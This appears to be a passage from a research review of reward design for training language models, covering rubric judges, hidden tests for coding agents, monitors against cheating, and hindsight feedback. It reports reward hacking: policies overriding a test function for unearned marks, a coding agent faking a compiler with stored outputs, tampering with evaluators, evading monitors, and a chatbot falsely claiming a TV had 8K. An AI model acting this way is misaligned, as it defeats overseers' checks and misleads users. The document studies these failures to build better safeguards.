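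All these figures are for grading finished responses. They don't measure how accurate the judge would remain if a policy trained against it and learned which responses it overrates.

### When the key is wrong or incomplete

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference in their prompt. Reliability dropped sharply across a broad set of models. The judges often ignored the reference and relied on facts from their training. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

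When a judge's memory conflicts with the answer key, the judge has no sure way to tell which is wrong. Overruling the key might protect training from a bad one, but the judge could also overrule a correct key on difficult questions, where it needs the key most.

A more common problem is a correct key that leaves out some valid answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined judgments of 624 answers to open-ended factual questions. Judging by the reference alone wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

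The paper also looked at 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the key is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. A policy trained on such a key would lose reward for some correct answers that the key's writer hadn't thought of.

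### When the policy also knows the material

OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were an early case of a major product trained with a judge that had privileged information. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a reward model that had access to the company's safety policies during reinforcement learning. Earlier methods also used written rules to label training data, but the model being trained learned only from the labels, not from the text of the rules.

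OpenAI also taught the rules to the policy. Before reinforcement learning, it put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt and collected responses that reasoned about them. It then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that the policy could recall the rules, which the reward model could read directly. OpenAI reports that o1 did better on safety tests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. The models differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reward model's access to the rules contributed.

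Shi and colleagues provide the more direct comparison. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then wrote five new answers to every prompt and judged them itself, comparing all ten pairs. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train each model to prefer its best answer to its worst. They did this once with the reference in the judge's prompt and once without it.

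The table gives each model's results on two benchmarks, in which a strong model compares its answers with those of GPT-4.

| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Judge without reference | Judge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 42.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 48.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 56.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 |

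The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points. Repeating the Llama experiment with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave gains of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the reference helped every time, and the comparison changes only what is in the judge's prompt.

This is good evidence that a reference can improve a judge's training signal, but it doesn't show whether hiding the reference from the policy helps, because the policy had already trained on the same references. Secrecy may not matter much for material the developer would be happy for the policy to learn, such as a safety rule. It matters more for an answer key, which a policy could repeat without doing the work.

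### How policies exploit a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy learns to exploit the mistakes of a judge with a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

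Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as false if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that were false, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
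| New credits that were false, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, most of what the policy appeared to learn late in training was false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. With the strong judge, the problem persisted but stayed stable.

The panel's findings were consistent with results on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

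The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

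Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. A small drop means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric. This measure followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, so it gave no warning. The measure can work when the reward fails because the rubric's text adds knowledge of the task, which Moya and colleagues proved a monitor needs.

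A judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

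The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. During training, answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Another proposal, Rubric Dropout, leaves random criteria out of the score during training.

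The panel without a rubric could also be wrong, since its members are language models too. HealthBench can't show which judgment is right, because most of the weight in its rubrics also goes to what an answer includes. But the panel's criticisms of length and accuracy are consistent with the researchers' counts of the claims in the answers.

### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies the most blatant of these errors, which it calls *vacuous credit*. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

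To test how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content, GPT-5.5 was used to delete whatever satisfied the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more, but the difference was surprisingly small.

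One such error can reverse a training update. In the corrosion example, answer B scored 0.4 and the others averaged 0.5, so training made B less likely. If the judge had wrongly given B the two points for the corrosion rate, B would have scored 0.6, and training would have made it more likely.

In MetaRubric, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies each criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether permitted evidence supports it. The method uses the lowest of the three scores. On tasks without a fixed answer, it adds a second reward based on the reference answer. Before training, a model turns the facts in the reference answer into multiple-choice questions. A small model then tries to answer them using only the policy's response, so the policy earns this reward only if its response contains those facts. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites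 unclear criteria and gives more weight to those that the policy often fails.

On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but the best of the other GRPO variants came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score on the hard portion of HealthBench by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

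### Which errors do the damage

Most of these experiments check a judge only against another judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task whose true score a program can compute. The policy must explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system applies a list of rules to ten features of the request, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and penalises it for citing irrelevant ones.

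The researchers trained models of about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact evaluator and against several flawed ones. Every policy started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Evaluator | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
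| Recall only | Checks only whether the relevant features are included | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether the answer cites each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Can't distinguish between similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model judge | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

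The policy hacked both the sufficiency and recall-only evaluators by padding its explanations. Citing every feature always satisfies both evaluators, and late in one run the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. The sufficiency evaluator's score on new cases was 0.940, but the true score was 0.667.

The outcome-only evaluator failed differently, because almost every answer had the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Noise made learning worse but gave the policy nothing to exploit.

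The out-of-date and coarse evaluators did little or no harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO mainly uses the ranking. The language model judge was harmless for the same reason, but its task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the program handled the rest of the evaluation. A judge that must decide whether an essay satisfies a rubric can go wrong in many more ways.

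These results suggest a test that developers can run before training. They write explanations of known quality and measure how often the evaluator prefers the worse of two, which Arunkumar and colleagues call its *selection error*. They also check whether the evaluator is *optimistic*, meaning that it scores too high on average, or *pessimistic*. In the original experiments, the loss of true score was roughly

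loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps that carry a signal,

with β = 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic evaluator does more damage because it rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

The formula doesn't carry over to other set-ups. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, both values of β were less than a third as large. Training on the sufficiency evaluator still lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Optimistic evaluators again did more damage for the same selection error.

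The test also requires examples whose true quality the developer knows, which are much harder to get for medical advice than for access rules. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) screens judges before training in another way. It starts from published ways of fooling judges and predicts which ones a policy will exploit when trained against a particular judge.

Answer keys and rubrics can lead judges to err in opposite directions, which matters if wrongly accepting an answer is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. The incomplete keys above caused 66 wrong rejections and only 5 wrong acceptances. GPT-4o-mini with a science rubric was more often too lenient, wrongly crediting 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refusing credit for 4.4%.

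Pessimistic judging can also do harm. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics, in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The two findings are compatible because a policy can learn to exploit a judge that reliably gives credit for a vague remark about regional guidelines, but it can't learn to exploit random errors.

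## Tests the coding agent never sees

Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps. Tests have become the standard reward for them because a confident explanation can sway a judge but doesn't affect whether code passes a test. However, tests cover only a limited number of cases.

### How tests become a reward

Developers can build these rewards in bulk from public code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a pipeline that starts from a GitHub pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The pipeline separates the fix from its tests and restores the project to its state before the fix. The policy gets the restored project and a description of the problem. When the policy finishes, a script runs the tests on its version, and the pass or fail result becomes the reward.

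Before using a test script, the pipeline checks that the script fails on the old code and passes on the code with the real fix. This shows that the tests can distinguish the broken program from one correct program, but they might still accept a wrong fix or reject a different correct one. The team found some tests that were unrelated to the described task and others that passed only if the output reproduced a typo from the original code.

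If the agent can read the tests, it can run them, fix whatever fails and run them again. Each round brings the program closer to passing those cases, but nothing in the loop rewards the agent for handling any others.

### Measuring the gap

SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures this problem by giving each task a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests.

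The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests mostly combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both suites, so an agent that follows the specification should pass both too.

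The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

The fake compiler had an even larger gap. OpenAI's Codex agent made it by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs in a table. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines.

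| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search procedure chose the program with the highest visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table. Ranking the two programs by the held-out tests would have reversed the choice. The gap between visible and held-out scores would make a poor reward, however, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

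Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, so those tests were little help in identifying which programs worked. The gap between visible and hidden test pass rates tended to grow with the size of the task, though size predicted it only roughly (R² = 0.21). The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

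Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with each of three search strategies. One strategy refined a single program step by step, another also kept the best version so far, and the third explored several branches. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Longer searches didn't reliably help either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each piece of code ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of a full training job. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

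### What the gap measures

A large gap doesn't always mean the agent gamed the tests. The stored-output compiler fits the formal definition of reward hacking, but the database may have been the best the agent could write. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more features that failed to work together. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, not because they are less inclined to cheat.

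The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible suite while keeping the held-out suite the same. If the agents had lacked only an incentive to make the features work together, this should have closed the gap. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. But on the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from a lack of skill, which hiding tests can reveal but can't fix.

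What the hidden tests cover matters more than how many there are. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler written by Opus 4.6 under human supervision. Its development target was a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of reporting an error. The development suite contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

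About half of the held-out tests for this task (150 of 299) came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development. Those 150 tests were hidden from the other agents but not during this compiler's development, so its held-out score is probably too high.

SpecBench had agents search for programs that passed the visible tests, and used hidden tests only to evaluate the resulting programs. It shows that hidden tests can expose bad programs. Because SpecBench trained no models, it doesn't show how a policy would change if its reward came from the hidden tests.

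### Training on hidden tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used hidden tests as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on programming puzzles from LeetCode. The prompt contained the puzzle and a few examples, but not the tests used for scoring. An answer earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled.

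The researchers left one loophole in the scoring program. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the answer defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, so the policy could get full marks for a wrong solution by writing a test function that did nothing.

The policy learned to do this in all ten training runs, even though it had never seen the tests, so hiding the tests doesn't prevent this kind of tampering. When the researchers closed the loophole, training on the same hidden tests made the policy much better at the puzzles. They didn't run a version in which the policy could read the tests, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from hiding them.

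### Penalising cheats or discarding them

Developers usually don't know which loopholes their scoring programs contain, so Wong and colleagues also tested ways to discourage cheating while the loophole stayed open. They added a *monitor*, a second evaluator that flags suspicious answers. Because they had planted the loophole themselves, they could give one version of the monitor perfect labels by running the original tests. A developer who could do the same would use those tests as the reward, but the perfect monitor is still useful as an experiment because it separates the problem of detecting cheats from that of deciding what to do with them.

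One option is to penalise a flagged answer by 3 points, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. The other is to discard the answer, so that it affects neither the group average nor the update. With discarding, the policy still learned to cheat in four of ten runs even when the labels were perfect, so that it never trained on a successful cheat.

The problem was that the labels counted an answer as cheating only if it both replaced the tests and gave a wrong solution. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the puzzle stayed in training and earned full reward, so the policy was still rewarded for replacing the tests.

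Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a puzzle. The last two columns of the table show how far each answer's reward is above or below the average.

| Kind of answer | Number | Original reward | With penalty | With discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 3 | 3.5 | +2.25 | +1.8 |
| Correct, replaces the tests | 1 | 3.5 | +2.25 | +1.8 |
| Wrong, replaces the tests | 6 | 3.5 | −0.75 | Discarded |
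| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 6 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.2 |

With the penalty, the seven answers that replace the tests have a combined score of 2.25 − 6 × 0.75 = −2.25, so training discourages replacing the tests overall. Discarding leaves only the correct one of the seven, with a score of +1.8, so training encourages replacing them. In the failed run that Wong and colleagues show in detail, most of the answers left after screening either replaced the tests alongside a correct solution or tried to cheat and failed.

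A better label would flag every answer that replaces the tests, whether or not the solution is right. In later experiments, the researchers came closer to this by combining discarding with a more sensitive monitor that also caught many unsuccessful attempts. Discarding can still be worth using because a penalty gives the policy a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. Stronger penalties generally suppressed more cheating but were more likely to teach the policy to evade detection.

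### How accurate the monitor has to be

A penalty can work even if the monitor makes mistakes, as long as honest work still pays better than cheating. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that gave the wrong label at random 10% of the time. A cheat then earns 0.5 points when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it doesn't, for an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

At the stage of training when cheating usually took off, the policy solved about 35% of the puzzles honestly. The monitor wrongly penalised a tenth of honest attempts, so their average reward was

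0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honesty therefore earned more reward. But if the policy had solved only 20% of the puzzles, both strategies would have earned 0.8. Harder problems make cheating relatively more rewarding, which is consistent with the experiments. Without any monitor, all ten runs on the standard puzzles ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

Real monitors did worse than this arithmetic suggests. The researchers used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as a judge and described the scoring process to it without mentioning the loophole. Before training, the judge labelled 86% of sample answers correctly, but most runs that used it still ended in cheating. A simulated monitor that made random errors and was right only 70% of the time worked at least as well.

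The judge's errors followed patterns that the policy could exploit. Under its supervision, cheating answers more often included an explanation after the code, and some printed the message "All tests passed!" Policies trained with a stronger judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. The two judges had almost the same accuracy before training, so comparing them only on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this difference.

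### Information the evaluator is better off without

Giving an evaluator more information can also make it worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CUA-GYM* when they built training tasks for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications through screenshots, clicks and typing. Each task needs a program that scores the result by inspecting the computer's state after the agent finishes.

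Language models build the tasks. One model, the Generator, writes two scripts, one that sets up the starting state and one that produces a correctly finished state. A second model, the Discriminator, writes the scoring program without access to the Generator's scripts or working files.

This barrier exists because when one model writes both the solution and the scoring program, the program tends to check whether the agent followed the solution's procedure, not whether it completed the task. Suppose the task is to highlight overdue invoices in a spreadsheet. The solution script might colour certain cells directly, while an agent might add a rule that colours overdue invoices automatically. A scoring program modelled on the script could look for directly coloured cells and reject the rule, even though the user would be happy with either.

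The Discriminator sees the task description and can inspect the starting and finished states. These show what a correct result looks like but not how the Generator produced it. The pipeline accepts a task only if both scripts run, the scoring program gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and an automatic scan finds no superficial checks, such as giving credit just because a file exists. The models get up to five rounds to meet these conditions.

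These conditions cover only two of the many states in which an agent could leave the computer. A scoring program could pass them and still give full marks to a wrong result that neither script produces. To catch such problems, Wang and colleagues had several other models review each task and had a strong agent attempt it. They then compared the scoring program's results with the judgment of a model that viewed the final screen. They acknowledge that this process can still miss loose checks. A program that checks only the final state also can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive one that produces the same final state.

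The finished dataset has 32,112 tasks. Training on part of it raised one model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The rewards were good enough to learn from, but these gains reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the barrier contributed. The main argument for the barrier is the designers' explanation of what goes wrong without it.

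The Qwen Team measured a milder version of the same trade-off. The team uses a judge to filter out bad tasks before training, and it tested whether the judge should see the real fix. Seeing the fix raised the judge's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 78.7 to 81.2 for deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. But it lowered the score for deciding whether the instructions were clear from 92.3 to 90.8. Both changes are small, but they suggest that a developer should choose what to show an evaluator separately for each judgment.

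### Combining tests with other evidence

Even well-hidden tests check only the final program, so they don't show whether the agent solved the problem or found the answer somewhere. The Qwen Team looked for shortcuts in the recorded actions of its model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks. It had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it.

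| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Overfitting to visible tests was common, but attempts that did so passed less often than average, as we would expect if the scoring tests checked more than the visible ones. But the agent may also have overfitted more often on harder tasks, so the figures don't prove that overfitting lowered the pass rate. Retrieving the solution was rarer and had the highest pass rate. Hidden tests can't discourage this shortcut, because a copied solution is correct.

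The team therefore added a monitor that reads the agent's commands, file edits and network requests, and penalises patterns such as opening the original pull request. A reviewing agent regularly examines recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the list of penalised patterns. The results below are averages over three software engineering benchmarks.

| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
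|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the model trained with the monitor solved many more problems without a known shortcut. The same monitor was used to train the model and to count the shortcuts, so any trick it couldn't recognise would appear in the table as a legitimate solution. Regular reviews reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

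*The Verification Horizon* compares possible rewards on three properties: whether they are practical at the scale of training, how closely they reflect what the user wants, and how hard they are for a policy to exploit. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language model judges can cover more, but a policy can learn to fool them. Human experts reflect what the user wants well and are hard to exploit, but they are too slow and expensive to score millions of attempts.

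The best combination also depends on the task. For web pages, the team first used judges that were given the code and screenshots, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that was also given recordings of the page being used in a browser avoided this problem and led to better results. The recordings showed how the page behaved, which was harder to fake with extra code.

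For large programs written from scratch, no fixed test suite can anticipate every design, so the team had an evaluator agent inspect each program and write its own tests. The team checked the evaluator against hidden test suites for 104 tasks. Given up to four programs for the same task, the evaluator chose the one that did best on the hidden tests 57.9% of the time with an early prompt and 67.4% with a later one. Some of the revisions addressed cases where the evaluator had sometimes fixed the policy's bugs before testing the program, or run the policy's own tests instead of writing new ones. Adding more rules to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 59.6%.

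The Qwen Team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward stays reliable as a policy improves, and that developers have to keep improving the evaluator alongside it. The experiments used the rewards for different kinds of tasks, so the results don't rank them. For software repair, the results do support combining tests with other evidence, because the monitor caught shortcuts that the tests had rewarded.

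## Feedback given after the outcome is known

Tests can grade a program as soon as the agent finishes it, but whether most advice was good depends on what the user does with it and how that turns out. A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation therefore has to guess the result, and the chatbot has influenced that guess throughout the conversation.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ratings given before the outcome is known reward a policy for raising expectations, whether or not they are met. The problem resembles Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation, except that the rater is missing a fact about the future instead of one in a hidden log. *RLHS* proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates the outcome and then asks for the rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would expose people to the consequences of bad advice.

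### Foresight and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know. Let z be the user's state of mind, which the policy's words have helped to shape. EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect over the next N steps if the world is in state s and the user acts as a person in state of mind z would. Liang and colleagues define two averages of this quantity:

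foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs,

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model's beliefs.

A world model simulates what happens next, and it can be a language model. In both averages, the policy's words affect what the user decides to do, as advice should. In the foresight value, they also affect the beliefs the user relies on to judge that decision. The hindsight value avoids this if the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. The world model may still make mistakes, but the policy's words can't directly cause them.

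The simulation has to stop somewhere, and the paper bounds the error this causes. If the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and each further step multiplies its weight by γ, then the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The bound shrinks as N grows because the discount makes distant losses small by assumption. A loss 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size, but a user who discovers decades later that pension advice was bad might not discount the loss so heavily. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that the user cares about it.

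### A television with the wrong screen

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the store's records, but the customer can't. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Choice | Price | Resolution on record | Utility if B isn't 8K | Utility if B is 8K |
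|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 | 1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that B is 8K. A customer who believes the false claim expects a utility of 1 from B, while one who hears the truth and buys C expects 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94, so the lie would get a slightly higher immediate rating. But B's true expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so honesty would get much higher ratings on average if customers rated after delivery.

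The simulator can penalise the lie even if it is inaccurate. Recommending C scores higher as long as the simulator's probability that B is 8K stays below 87%, so an estimate of 60% instead of 20% would give the same result.

However, hindsight offers little protection if the simulator shares the policy's errors. If the simulator wrongly treats B as 8K, the policy will get full marks for selling it. Liang and colleagues argue that the policy has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's inaccuracies, because they don't depend on what the policy says. But the policy influences which product the customer buys, so it can learn to recommend products the simulator overrates.

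*ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a model on simulated clinical encounters, which produce no real patient outcomes, so it scores the model by proxies. The paper warns that without evidence from real clinical practice, the policy and its verifier could end up with the same blind spots.

### Results with simulated and human customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping task, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and then chose the store with the better service. With immediate feedback, it chose the store before receiving any information about the outcome of its purchase. With *partial hindsight*, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product met its requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it first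 received all the outcome information.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of two assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each assistant with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps sampling new answers from the policy as it changes.

Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback got mostly top satisfaction ratings, but its average true utility was −0.71. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, satisfaction stayed high and true utility rose to +0.18, which is slightly better than buying nothing but far from the ideal score of 1.

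Immediate feedback produced a wider gap between satisfaction and utility with PPO than with DPO. In the DPO runs on Llama-2-7B, partial hindsight narrowed the gap and oracle hindsight made the two measures agree. The method also worked when the model being trained generated the simulation itself, with a true utility of +0.12. But a shop is easy to simulate, because a television either has the required feature or lacks it.

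The researchers also recruited 200 people online to try ten of the shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a Llama-3-8B model trained by DPO on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
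| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two models. The study was artificial in that participants picked questions from a short menu, read answers the models had generated in advance, and shopped for requirements the researchers had assigned them.

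Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the hindsight-trained models did better with both algorithms than those trained on immediate feedback. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the hindsight model 0.50. The drop from 0.44 to 0.43 is too small to show that immediate feedback made the model less truthful in general, but the hindsight model's gain is larger.

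### Real events as reward

Forecasting is well suited to training on real outcomes because a model usually can't change an event by predicting it. For this reason, *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses resolved events as rewards. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that collects a policy's predictions about future events and assigns rewards once the results are known.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) avoids waiting for outcomes by using more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that have already resolved. The policy searches the web for evidence, and filters limit the results to information published before each question's cutoff date. Its reward comes from the Brier score, which is (p − y)² for a forecast of probability p, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true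 belief.

Training improved the model's calibration by 30–40%. On 265 questions, the trained model, which has 3 billion active parameters, scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That difference is too small to rank the two, but the smaller model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

Single outcomes are noisy, however. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO compares forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.36, and training favours the better forecast. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.16, and training favours the worse one. The average penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so training favours the better forecast over many questions, even though it favours the worse one 30% of the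 time.

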